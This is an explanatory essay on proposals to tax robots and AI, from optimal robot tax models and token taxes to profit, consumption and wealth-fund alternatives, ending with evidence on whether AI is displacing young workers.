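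They based their measurements on research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that the industrial robots American employers added between 1990 and 2007 lowered wages by about 0.4%. The April 2022 manuscript put the best robot tax between 3.78% and 6.42%. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) gives the published version's range as 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off."

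The same formula gives a tax on imports of 0.03% to 0.11%. The theory therefore supports Summers's comparison between robots and trade, but it justifies a small tax on both, while his argument implies no tax on either. In an earlier version of the paper, Costinot and Werning showed that technological progress is still worth having when the government's taxes are imperfect, a conclusion Summers would welcome.

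Costinot and Werning also find that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality increases. The tax depends on how much one more robot affects wages, and that effect may be small in an economy that already has many robots. However, their figures come from factory robots. If AI affects relative wages more strongly, the same method could produce a higher tax.

Thuemmel (2018) divided workers into those who do routine work, non-routine mental work and non-routine manual work. Routine jobs tend to pay middling wages, so a robot tax that raises those wages narrows the gap between the middle and the top but can widen the gap between the middle and the bottom. In that version of the paper, the best US robot tax was positive, brought small gains and became negligible as robots got cheaper.

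The published version, Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023), reversed the order, finding that the government should subsidise robots while they are expensive and tax them as they get cheaper. It also found that a government gets most of the available benefit by adjusting its income tax well, and that taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing. The reversal is a reason to distrust any precise forecast of how a robot tax should change over time. The finding that a separate robot tax adds little is more reliable, since it appears in both versions.

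### When displaced workers cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue for taxing automation even if the government does not want to reduce inequality. Their model has one occupation that firms can automate and another that they cannot. Workers in the automated occupation must wait for a chance to move, may spend time unemployed or retraining, and are less productive in their new occupation. They also have little ability to borrow.

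Suppose a worker's pay falls from $50,000 to $25,000 for three years and then recovers to $45,000. The worker would like to borrow against the later pay, but lenders are wary of people between jobs. An extra $1,000 during the bad years is therefore worth far more to the worker than the same amount ten years later. A company deciding how much to automate weighs present and future profits using the market interest rate, which doesn't reflect the worker's greater need for money during the bad years. As a result, companies automate too much while displaced workers are short of money. If those workers could borrow freely, or if the government gave them enough to live on, this reason for the tax would disappear.

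In the version of the model that Beraja and Zorzi fitted to the US economy, the best tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final level. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption. Other workers lose 0.19%, later generations lose 0.08%, and society as a whole gains 0.20%.

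That last figure is sensitive to how the economists build the model. Beraja and Zorzi (2022) had put the gain at 4% in their working paper, twenty times the published estimate. The case for slowing automation survived the revision, but the benefit now looks about as small as in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*

Summers would say that the government should help displaced workers directly. Beraja and Zorzi accept that adequate payments would be better than a tax, but doubt that governments will make them. The government would have to pay the average affected worker about $20,000 in wage supplements to help them as much as the tax does. The total would be far more than the United States budgets for Trade Adjustment Assistance, its programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. Loans that displaced workers repay out of later earnings would address the borrowing problem more cheaply,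 although people whose pay never recovered could not repay them.

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) likewise calculates temporary taxes to soften the effects of automation on people in routine jobs. In these models, a robot tax helps workers when the government has no better way to do so, either because it cannot tax winners and losers separately or because displaced workers cannot borrow and it will not pay them enough. If the government could tax the two groups separately and pay displaced workers enough, the models would give it little reason to tax robots.

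The models also support a much smaller tax than Gates's. If a robot costs $10 an hour and replaces a $20-an-hour worker, a tax equal to the worker's payroll tax would be $3.06 an hour, or about 31% of the robot's cost. A 5% tax would add 50 cents. Gates could object that these economists leave out the value of work for its own sake. If work has benefits that neither wages nor prices reflect, the best tax would be higher than they calculate, though nobody has shown that the difference is large enough to justify 31%.

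### If AI replaces most work

The robots in these models leave plenty of work for people. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (Nakatani and Miyamoto, 2026) includes AI as well as robots in a model of the US economy, but still assumes that machines replace only unskilled workers. Nakatani and Miyamoto change one tax at a time and look for the rate that gives the highest welfare once the economy has fully adjusted. In their model, the best robot tax is zero, because the harm from lost investment outweighs the benefit of redistribution.

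In their main case, the government does best by cutting taxes on unskilled wages and especially on consumption, even though this can leave displaced workers worse off. If machines can replace unskilled workers very easily, the government should instead raise the consumption tax and give the money to the workers who lost out.

Nakatani and Miyamoto's approach favours opponents of a robot tax in two ways. It ignores the years of adjustment, when Beraja and Zorzi find the tax useful. It also measures social welfare by adding up percentage gains and losses, so a 2% gain for someone who lives off investments outweighs a 1% loss for an unskilled worker.

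Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, consider a much more extreme future, in which machines can do virtually all valuable work. They agree with Gates that taxes on wages would then fail to support the government. Let *α* be the share of national income that goes to capital, and let *ε* measure how strongly people cut their hours when their take-home pay falls. The most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of national output, is

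(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)).

If *ε* is 0.5 and workers receive 60% of national income, a tax on wages can raise at most about 46% of output. If workers receive 20%, the maximum drops to 18%, which is less than the roughly 25% that US governments now collect from all taxes. AI could make the economy so much larger that the wage tax still raised more dollars than today, but the revenue would be a smaller share of output.

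Korinek and Lockwood would start with a tax on consumption, at least while people still consume most of what the economy produces. A consumption tax falls on whatever people spend, whether the money came from wages, shares or robots. If the rate stays constant, it takes the same share whether people spend their money now or save it for later. A 25% consumption tax is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth. A tax on the ordinary return from machines, by contrast, discourages people from building more of them.

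Korinek and Lockwood oppose robot taxes but support a great deal of redistribution. They combine a consumption tax with an equal payment to everyone, because the tax alone would hit people who spend all their income hardest. If the United States replaced all its existing taxes with one on consumption, the rate would have to be about 37.5%. At that rate, with a payment of, say, $10,000, someone who spends $20,000 before tax would pay $7,500 in tax and come out $2,500 ahead, while someone who spends $1 million would pay $365,000 after subtracting the payment. In the extreme case where nobody earns wages, they conclude that the rate should be as high as practical limits such as tax evasion allow.

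Korinek and Lockwood would accept a token tax, but only on AI that people use for their own consumption. They would tax a family that uses AI to plan its holidays but exempt a law firm that uses it for work. Gates wants nearly the opposite, because he hopes a token tax will make the law firm less eager to replace its paralegals. Korinek is an unpaid member of the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, which sells tokens to businesses, but the company had no input into the paper.

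Korinek and Lockwood's argument against taxing machines rests on assumptions that may fail just when AI is displacing people. They show that a government can make everyone better off by replacing a tax on capital income with a consumption tax, provided that people can borrow freely and each person's earning power stays the same relative to everyone else's. A paralegal who loses a career to AI may meet neither condition. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that some people could then lose from the change. They also note that economists disagree about taxing capital. Diamond, who helped prove the production efficiency theorem, has recommended taxing capital income in work with Emmanuel Saez.

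Korinek and Lockwood focus on raising revenue, but they also discuss another reason for a robot tax, from work Korinek published with the economist Joseph Stiglitz in 2025. A tax on machines that replace workers encourages inventors to develop tools that help workers instead. When redistribution is costly, this can justify some loss of efficiency. The approach works only while human labour has substantial value, because tools for workers will do little good once machines are better and cheaper at nearly everything. A robot tax for this purpose would therefore have to come early in the transition.

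They also give a stricter version of Gates's argument about the value of work. If people understand what work does for them, and their work affects nobody else, the government should give them money and let them decide whether to work. Paying people only if they work makes sense when their work benefits others, for example by strengthening social ties or political stability, or when people underestimate how much they benefit from it. Gates suggests that both are true.

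In the more distant future that Korinek and Lockwood describe, even a consumption tax could fail. AI systems might own most of the economy and use its output for their own purposes, or a few owners who already have everything they want might reinvest nearly all their profits. Humans would then consume only a small part of what the economy produced. To raise revenue from the rest, the government would have to tax the AI systems' capital, including computers and robots.

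Korinek and Lockwood compare setting the tax to deciding how much to harvest from a growing tree. A higher tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to grow for later. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. It rises to around 11% if people are less willing to trade consumption today for consumption later and AI capital grows quickly. Even at this stage, Korinek and Lockwood would tax only the robots that AI systems own.

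## Proposals to tax profits or share ownership instead

A government can collect part of the income from AI without making AI more expensive to use. It can tax profits, tax what people buy, or take a stake in AI companies. Some version of this approach has supporters with very different politics, including Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Sanders wants the public to own a 50% stake in each of the largest AI companies, presumably including OpenAI.

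### Taxing profits

Economists who prefer a profit tax usually mean a tax on *pure profit*, which is what a firm has left after paying for everything it uses, including the return its investors could have earned elsewhere. Such a tax does not change which mix of workers and machines is most profitable.

An ordinary corporate tax can also take part of the normal return that investors need, which discourages investment. Expensing, which lets a firm write off the full cost of an investment immediately, prevents this. For example, if investors want 10% a year, a firm might spend $100 on a machine that brings in $110 a year later and then wears out. With a 21% tax and expensing, the firm saves $21 in tax immediately, so the machine costs it $79. A year later it pays $23.10 in tax and keeps $86.90, which is 10% more than $79. The immediate write-off that Gates complains about therefore also keeps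 a profit tax from discouraging investment.

An *excess-profits tax* exempts a normal return and taxes the rest, often at a high rate. A normal return is hard to define in a risky business. Investors who back ten AI start-ups and lose their money on nine need the tenth to earn far more than 10%.

In April, OpenAI published a policy paper, introduced in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). OpenAI suggests higher taxes on corporate income and on rich people's capital gains, or "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns", a phrase quoted by Fortune (2026) that could describe an excess-profits tax. It also suggests exploring taxes on automated labour, so it doesn't rule out a robot tax. But it names no corporate tax rate, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*, and calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Anton Leicht, a visiting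 scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, dismissed the paper as "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism".

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who invested early in OpenAI, would tax capital gains at the same rates as wages and use the money to abolish federal income tax for people earning less than $100,000. Gates made a similar proposal about capital gains in 2019. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, the Tax Policy Center expects closing the gap between taxes on capital and labour to do more for the federal budget than a narrow tax on AI. But higher capital gains rates would miss the unrealised gains that make up many of the largest AI fortunes.

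Daniel Bunn and Alex Muresiano of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours low rates on broad tax bases, see no need for a new tax. In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* (2026), they argue that a token tax would penalise companies for adopting new technology. They say AI companies' shares have risen sharply without matching taxable profits so far, but existing taxes will collect money when the companies earn those profits or investors sell their shares.

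That plan is sensible if AI displaces people slowly, but if it displaces them quickly, the government could need the money years before the profits appear. Greg Casar makes a related point when defending his token tax in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog. He says revenue from a tax on AI use would grow as AI replaced more people, whereas corporate profits "could be related or unrelated to the A.I. itself".

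Companies can also move profits to countries with low taxes, for instance by having a subsidiary there own their software. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) includes a remedy from the tax expert David Gamage, under which governments would treat a multinational and its subsidiaries as one company and divide its profit according to where its customers are. If 40% of an AI company's sales were in the United States, the United States would tax 40% of its worldwide profit, wherever the company kept its software.

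### The same sum from one firm

Suppose a firm has sales of $7 million a year and 100 office jobs that each cost it $60,000. AI could do 50 of the jobs for $40,000 each and the other 50, which are harder, for $56,000 each. To raise $400,000 a year from this firm, the government could charge $8,000 for each job that AI does or tax the firm's profit at about 18%.

| | Jobs automated | Profit before tax | Tax | Owners keep |
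|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 100 | $2.2 million | $0 | $2.2 million |
| $8,000 for each job AI does | 50 | $2.0 million | $400,000 | $1.6 million |
| 18% tax on profit | 100 | $2.2 million | $400,000 | $1.8 million |

The tax on AI raises the cost of automating a harder job to $64,000, so the firm keeps people in those jobs. It still automates the easier ones, at $48,000 each. Under the profit tax, the firm automates both kinds of job, because the tax doesn't change whether automating a job is cheaper than employing a person.

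Although the government collects the same amount under both taxes, the owners are $200,000 worse off under the tax on AI because the firm spends an extra $4,000 on each of the 50 jobs it would otherwise have automated. A higher profit tax could collect that $200,000 too and give each of the 50 displaced workers $4,000 a year, but this would fully compensate them only if they found new jobs paying at least $56,000. Gates doubts that they will, and if he is right, $4,000 a year is a small amount to spend to keep someone in work.

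Gates also expects competition to force firms to pass their savings on to customers, which would leave little profit to tax. If this firm's rivals also automate, price cuts might reduce its sales from $7 million to $5 million. After paying $4.8 million for AI, it would have a profit of $200,000, and the 18% tax would raise only about $36,000. No profit tax could raise $400,000 from this firm, but a tax on AI use could if its rivals also paid it, because they would all raise their prices to cover it.

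The missing $2 million has gone to the firm's customers. Some of the $4.8 million the firm spends on AI may be profit for the AI developer, and a profit tax could collect part of that. The revenue a profit tax loses to competition therefore depends mostly on whether AI developers compete as fiercely as the firms that buy from them.

### Taxing consumption

A consumption tax reaches the gains that customers receive through lower prices, as well as whatever owners spend. Korinek and Lockwood favour one for an economy in which wages no longer matter much. The usual form is a *value-added tax*, or VAT, which every country in the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, has except the United States.

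Under a VAT, each firm charges tax on its sales and deducts the tax it has paid on its purchases. Suppose the rate is 20% and a law firm buys $1,000 of AI tokens. It pays the AI company $1,200 and later deducts the $200 in tax from the VAT it owes on its own bills. The tokens still cost it $1,000, so the tax doesn't affect its choice between AI and a paralegal. The firm's client pays the tax in either case.

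John Horton, an economist at MIT who advises Anthropic, calls such taxes "non-distortionary and to an extent, self-enforcing". They partly enforce themselves because every business customer wants an invoice so that it can deduct the tax shown on it. "Non-distortionary" is an overstatement while people still work for wages, because a tax on what wages can buy also makes work less rewarding.

Korinek and Lockwood would pair a consumption tax with an equal payment to everyone, to protect people who spend all they earn. Even so, the tax would collect little from a billionaire who lives modestly and reinvests the rest of their income. That money may be taxed when someone eventually spends it, but the fortune keeps growing until then.

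### Public stakes in AI companies

Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders explains that he chose shares over profits because shares are "far more valuable". AI companies' share prices reflect the profits investors expect over decades, so taking shares now would give the public a claim on those future profits.

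Even a company with little cash can pay a tax in shares, and nobody has to value the company, because half of the shares are half of the company at any price. LPE Project, which publishes legal scholars' writing on political economy, supports such non-cash taxes, arguing that governments have unnecessarily limited themselves to collecting money.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates the fund's value at current share prices and proposes to pay out 5% of it a year, which is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Few fast-growing companies pay their shareholders close to 5% a year, so the fund would probably have to sell shares to make the payments. The bill would also force companies that run both AI and other businesses to separate them, so that the public gets its stake in the AI business.

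A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down and block harmful decisions. But the annual payments would depend on the same companies growing, so delaying a dangerous product might reduce everyone's payment. The government would also be regulating companies that it half owned.

A half share in a company works much like a 50% tax on everything it pays its shareholders, and gives the company no new reason to prefer people or machines. But taking that share could discourage future investment, because investors deciding whether to fund the next AI company would wonder whether a one-time tax would be repeated.

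OpenAI also wants a public wealth fund that pays its returns directly to citizens, but it leaves open where the money would come from. *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* quotes a more specific proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to tax companies above a certain size at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 27. Investors could at least anticipate the tax, because it would recur every year.

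Altman met Sanders in June to discuss a public stake in OpenAI, Fortune (2026) reported in September. The idea also has some Republican support. Vice President JD Vance said that President Trump favours giving Americans a stake in AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Vance said Trump prefers "pre-distribution", in which people own assets from the start, to cash payments. Newsday stressed that Sanders would go much further than either Trump or Altman.

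All of these plans depend on the owners of AI companies capturing a large part of the gains. The history of railways gives some reason to doubt that they will. Most of the growth that railways made possible went to people who bought and sold goods that had become cheaper to transport, and much less went to the railways' owners. A fund that held shares only in AI developers would do badly if the same happened with AI. OpenAI's version would reduce this risk by also investing in companies that use AI.

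### Anthropic and Dario Amodei

Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework in June, with different measures for three levels of unemployment. At about 5% unemployment, it would extend the investment accounts that the federal government has begun to open for children, aiming eventually to cover every working-age adult. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also by Anthropic, notes that these accounts can currently hold only index funds. The framework would let them hold shares in AI companies too, and people could withdraw money for retraining or moving house. If an account starts with $1,000 and grows by 7% a year, it will hold about $3,900 after 20 years. Anthropic accepts that this would do little for someone who loses a job soon.

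If unemployment reached about 10%, Anthropic would support expanding unemployment insurance and adopting rules that slow the replacement of workers. It says these rules must apply to every firm, for the same reason that Gates thinks no employer can resist automation alone.

In its framework, Anthropic considers new taxes only if unemployment exceeds historical peaks. It lists taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use as possible revenue sources, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". The headline *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) therefore overstates the framework, although Anthropic says it is willing to pay its "fair share".

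Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further by suggesting a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, which he admitted was against his economic interest, according to Fortune. This is a kind of token tax. A company with $10 billion in such revenue would owe $300 million even if it was losing money, whereas it would owe no profit tax until it made a profit.

In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei is less specific about the tax. If AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, he writes, the government could fund a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. Before that, he would use wage insurance, training grants and tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs. He would "readily accept" the inefficiency of such policies because he expects faster growth from AI to offset it, an argument Gates also makes for the robot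 tax.

### Payments to everyone

Most of these proposals need a way to get the money to people. Paying everyone the same amount avoids having to decide who lost a job because of AI, which Bunn and Muresiano point out is difficult. Trade Adjustment Assistance has reached few of the people it was meant for, partly because it is hard to show that foreign competition caused a particular layoff. Bunn and Muresiano would improve ordinary unemployment insurance, which doesn't depend on why a job disappeared.

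The drawback of universal payments is their cost. Sanders's $1,000 a year would replace only 2% of a $50,000 salary, but paying everyone $1,000 a month would cost about $4 trillion a year. A fund that paid out 5% a year would have to be worth about $80 trillion to cover that. Payments on that scale become affordable only if AI makes the economy much larger, so they would work better in the distant future than in the next few years.

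Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman, therefore proposes starting the payments only when AI displaces workers on a meaningful scale. Wang (2026) reports that his "AI Dividend" would be funded by a tax on AI use, public stakes in AI companies and changes to the taxes on labour and capital. Bores calls it "an insurance policy". His plan, like Casar's bill, needs an agreed measure of how many jobs AI has taken.

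Casar rejects small universal payments as "dystopic" and would spend the money on creating jobs. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, would do the same, and wants to tax AI agents more than workers. In an interview with the economist Paul Krugman (2026), *Catching Up With Ro Khanna*, he proposed a federal jobs programme costing about $50 billion a year, funded by a token tax. He also proposes a modest wealth tax in an article for Fox News.

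His $50 billion programme would employ a million people at $50,000 a job. Raising that much from Amodei's 3% tax would require almost $1.7 trillion a year in AI revenue, while a 10% tax would require $500 billion.

Khanna also wants employees to have a say when their company plans layoffs, and raises the possibility of giving them a share of the profits from AI. A profit share would help people who keep their jobs more than those who lose them, and it would be worth little in industries where competition leaves no profit to share.

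### If machines can do everything

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, economist Philip Trammell and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that if machines could do all the work that people do now, a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, would be "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme."

Trammell and Patel begin with the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing because rich people save more than others and earn more on their savings. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when rich people accumulate more hammers, each one earns less and workers become more valuable. But a robot can use the third hammer, and once robots can do everything, owners can keep adding robots without running short of workers, and nearly all income goes to the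 owners.

Ownership is already very unequal. The poorer half of American households own only 1% of the shares that households hold in public companies. Many poorer families' main asset is a house, which plays no part in building or running robots. Richer investors can also buy into fast-growing private companies that are closed to everyone else. If one family is 100 times as rich as another, and its fortune grows by 10% a year while the other's grows by 8%, it will be 250 times as rich after 50 years.

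The tax has to be worldwide because investors can put their money elsewhere, and full automation would let them do it faster. Suppose two countries start with equal capital, and investors then send all new investment to the one with lower taxes. If capital earns 5% a year, that country takes most of a decade to have twice as much capital as the other, but at 100% a year it takes less than a year. Today, large countries can put pressure on a small tax haven, but a haven full of robots might outgrow them all. Trammell and Patel find only a "tenuous hope" that AI itself will help governments cooperate.

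They accept that the tax would slow growth more than a capital tax does now. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily. People seem to care less about money they leave to heirs than about money they will spend themselves, so taxing inheritances should discourage less saving.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht replies that workers' share of income could fall a long way without approaching zero. For all income to go to capital, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people, or new machines must remain profitable however many already exist. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet because old machines become obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, new machines must keep earning 33% a year indefinitely.

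Albrecht also argues that workers would end up paying the tax. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% after tax. With a 20% tax, a machine must earn 5% before tax, so nobody builds one that would earn 4.5%. The savers still get their 4%, but workers have fewer machines, which lowers their wages. A worldwide tax stops people from moving their money abroad, but they can still spend it instead of saving it. In this model, workers would be worse off in the long run even if the government gave them all the revenue.

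This objection to taxing capital is strong while machines still make workers more productive, but weaker for machines that replace workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that industrial robots lowered American wages, so fewer robots might have meant higher wages. If wages have already become a tiny part of income, as Trammell and Patel assume, lowering them further matters much less than what the tax can pay for.

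Others question whether capital is the right thing to tax. Albrecht cites the economist Basil Halperin, who notes that governments could still tax consumption or land. Trammell and Patel think a tax on natural resources would raise too little, because such resources account for only about 5% of world income. But in a note they added later, they agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back equally to everyone, would discourage saving less than a capital tax. Such a tax could give everyone a comfortable income while a few families came to own all the robots. Trammell and Patel object to that outcome because they expect political power to go to the owners. If ownership doesn't matter, they write, the state might as well own all the capital and share out the proceeds.

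Trammell has since questioned the premise of full automation. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, he points out that people want some things partly because a human makes them. A concert by robots might sound identical to one by human musicians but be worth less to the audience. If people spend much of their growing wealth on such things, workers could keep a substantial share of income, and a tax on wages would still raise money.

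The essay also assumes that people will keep owning the capital. A commenter objected that AI systems may end up owning nearly all of it, because they will understand a fast-changing economy better than human investors do. A tax on rich people's fortunes would then miss most of the world's wealth, and governments would need something closer to the tax on AI systems' capital that Korinek and Lockwood propose.

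## Whether AI is displacing workers and widening inequality

AI has clearly made some people very rich, but it is much harder to establish whether it has put many people out of work. The best evidence so far is about workers in their early twenties, a fairly small group.

### The Stanford payroll study

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a payroll company for American employers. They followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do. Software development and customer service are among the more exposed.

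Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were about 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the rest. That 19% gap is the study's headline figure, up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in exposed jobs show no comparable gap.

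The 19% is the gap in job growth between the more and less exposed groups, not the share of young workers who have lost their jobs. For every 1,000 young workers in November 2022, about 570 were in the two most exposed groups and 430 were in the others. By June 2026 there were about 507 and 473, for a total of 980. Young people therefore hold about 2% fewer jobs than before, and most of the change is in which jobs they hold. The gap also partly counts the same people twice, since a graduate who becomes an electrician instead of a programmer lowers employment in the exposed groups and raises it in the others.

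Even so, young workers have fallen behind. Employment at these firms grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% for people aged 35 to 40.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at the firms they followed rose by about 6% overall and about 4% in the occupations most exposed to AI. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment has little effect on the total.

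The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them since 2022. In his GeekWire article, Etzioni describes the damage as "jobs that never get posted." Gates wants to spend revenue from a robot tax on retraining and unemployment benefits, but these mostly go to people who have lost a job, and someone who has never had one generally can't claim unemployment insurance in the United States.

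The pattern in the payroll records also fits poorly with one economic argument for a robot tax. In Rebelo and his co-authors' model, the tax helps older workers who can't leave routine jobs, and the government drops it so that young people will train for other work. In the payroll records, older workers are doing fine, while young people who trained for office work are struggling.

### Whether AI caused the gap

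The best reason to suspect AI of affecting employment is that job growth varies with how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on which occupations' tasks people bring to Claude, and whether they hand over the whole task or work on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this data to compare occupations. For each standard deviation increase in automation (a typical difference between occupations), employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. The effect shrank steadily with age. Where people used Claude more to assist their own work, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster.

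That pattern makes sense if AI is good at work that relies on knowledge people can write down. A new lawyer knows mostly what is in textbooks, while an experienced one also knows which clients will settle. High interest rates or the end of remote work would not obviously produce the same pattern.

Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. Most exposed jobs are for graduates, so anything else that reduced demand for young graduates would look much like an effect of AI. The table shows the percentage-point difference in employment growth for 22-to-25-year-olds between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

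| Adjustment | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Interest rates, degrees and remote work | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes little difference. Adjusting for education cuts the gap by half or more, and none of the estimates in the last two rows is statistically significant at the 5% level. But if AI is hurting young graduates because it can do graduate work, adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree, which is hard to explain by a surplus of graduates.

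There are two other reasons for caution. Employment in the most and least exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, although by November 2022 the exposed ones were back to roughly their pre-pandemic level. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. ADP's customers in the sample are mostly larger firms, and a larger share of their workers are in exposed occupations than in the country as a whole.

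In a summary of the new results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the same three economists say that they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused, and that their estimates have become more sensitive to how they adjust for overall hiring at each firm. AI probably caused some of the gap, because the gap has kept growing long after interest rates peaked and is largest where people use AI to automate. But AI could easily account for only half of the 19% gap, or less.

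### Other evidence on young workers

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for the shortage of openings for young people that Gates says worries him most. They used data for June, July and August 2026 from the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Unemployment among recent graduates is always high in summer, because many have only just started looking for work, so they compared the 2026 rate with the rates in earlier summers and found no jump. The rate also had not risen significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or among young people without degrees.

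They also counted people who said they wanted a job but were not looking for one. This added nearly two percentage points to recent graduates' unemployment rate, but the rate still did not increase significantly in 2026.

These results are more compatible with the Stanford study than they seem. Fairlie and Wu would not count a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now manages a shop as unemployed, yet ADP's records would include one fewer young programmer. AI could be pushing graduates into worse jobs without leaving them jobless. The household survey also covers far fewer people than ADP's records, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider it too imprecise for studying young workers in particular occupations. Fairlie and Wu could therefore have missed a modest rise in unemployment.

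Other researchers have interpreted the same labour market differently. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) put unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026 and said AI might be partly responsible. A Brookings review of recent research found the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature.

Anil Gupta, a professor of strategy at the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business, replies to Gates more directly in the school's *Smith’s Anil Gupta Pushes Back on Bill Gates’ AI Job‑Loss Warnings* (2026). He accepts that Gates may be right about widespread job losses but sees no evidence of them yet. American employers advertised 4.2 million new jobs in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 4.0 million in the same quarter of 2019. Jobs for people with up to a year's experience made up 12.6% of these advertisements, compared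 with 11.7% when ChatGPT came out and 8.7% in early 2018. Gupta says that share would be falling if AI were eliminating entry-level jobs. He expects employers to favour young people because they cost less and are more used to AI.

Gupta's figures count against Etzioni's description of jobs that never get posted, at least for entry-level work in general. But they stop at the end of 2025 and cover every kind of occupation, so a rise in advertisements for trainee nurses could hide a fall in those for trainee programmers. Advertisements also don't always lead to hires, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling. Payroll records are better evidence because they count people whom firms pay.

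If AI does start to replace many people, Gupta would shorten the working week. Going from five days to four cuts each person's hours by 20%, so the same number of people could stay in work if AI took over a fifth of the work. To keep their income, workers would need the same pay for four days as for five. Whether employers could pay that depends on how much AI saves them after its own cost.

Economists at the Federal Reserve are closer to Gupta's view than to Gates's. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) describe the effects on jobs so far as small and mixed, with some impact on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. They report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, but expect most of the transition to come later. Athreya (2026), the director of research at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also finds muted effects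 so far in *AI's Impact on Labor and Hiring*. An article for the Council on Foreign Relations is more pessimistic, treating it as fairly settled that AI will hurt the job market and focusing mainly on how much.

### The latest job figures

The US unemployment rate was 4.1% in July 2026. Figures released on 4 December put it at 4.0% in November, although the number of jobs fell by 6,000 that month. Analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and the government also cut its earlier job figures for September and October by a total of 78,000, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*.

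Unemployment can fall while jobs disappear if people stop looking for work. Rainey reports that the labour force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one) shrank by about 178,000 in November and by a million over the year. It might shrink like this if AI were making people give up looking for work.

However, the fall over the year probably comes from a change in population estimates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adopts new estimates every January without correcting its older figures, which can make the labour force appear to shrink overnight. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, uses an experimental series from the bureau that removes this break, and finds that the labour force grew by 337,000, down from more than a million the year before. Berger points to slow growth in the number of available workers, and thinks the economy now needs far fewer new jobs each month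 to keep unemployment steady. The average of 47,000 new jobs a month over the past three months was enough to reduce unemployment slightly.

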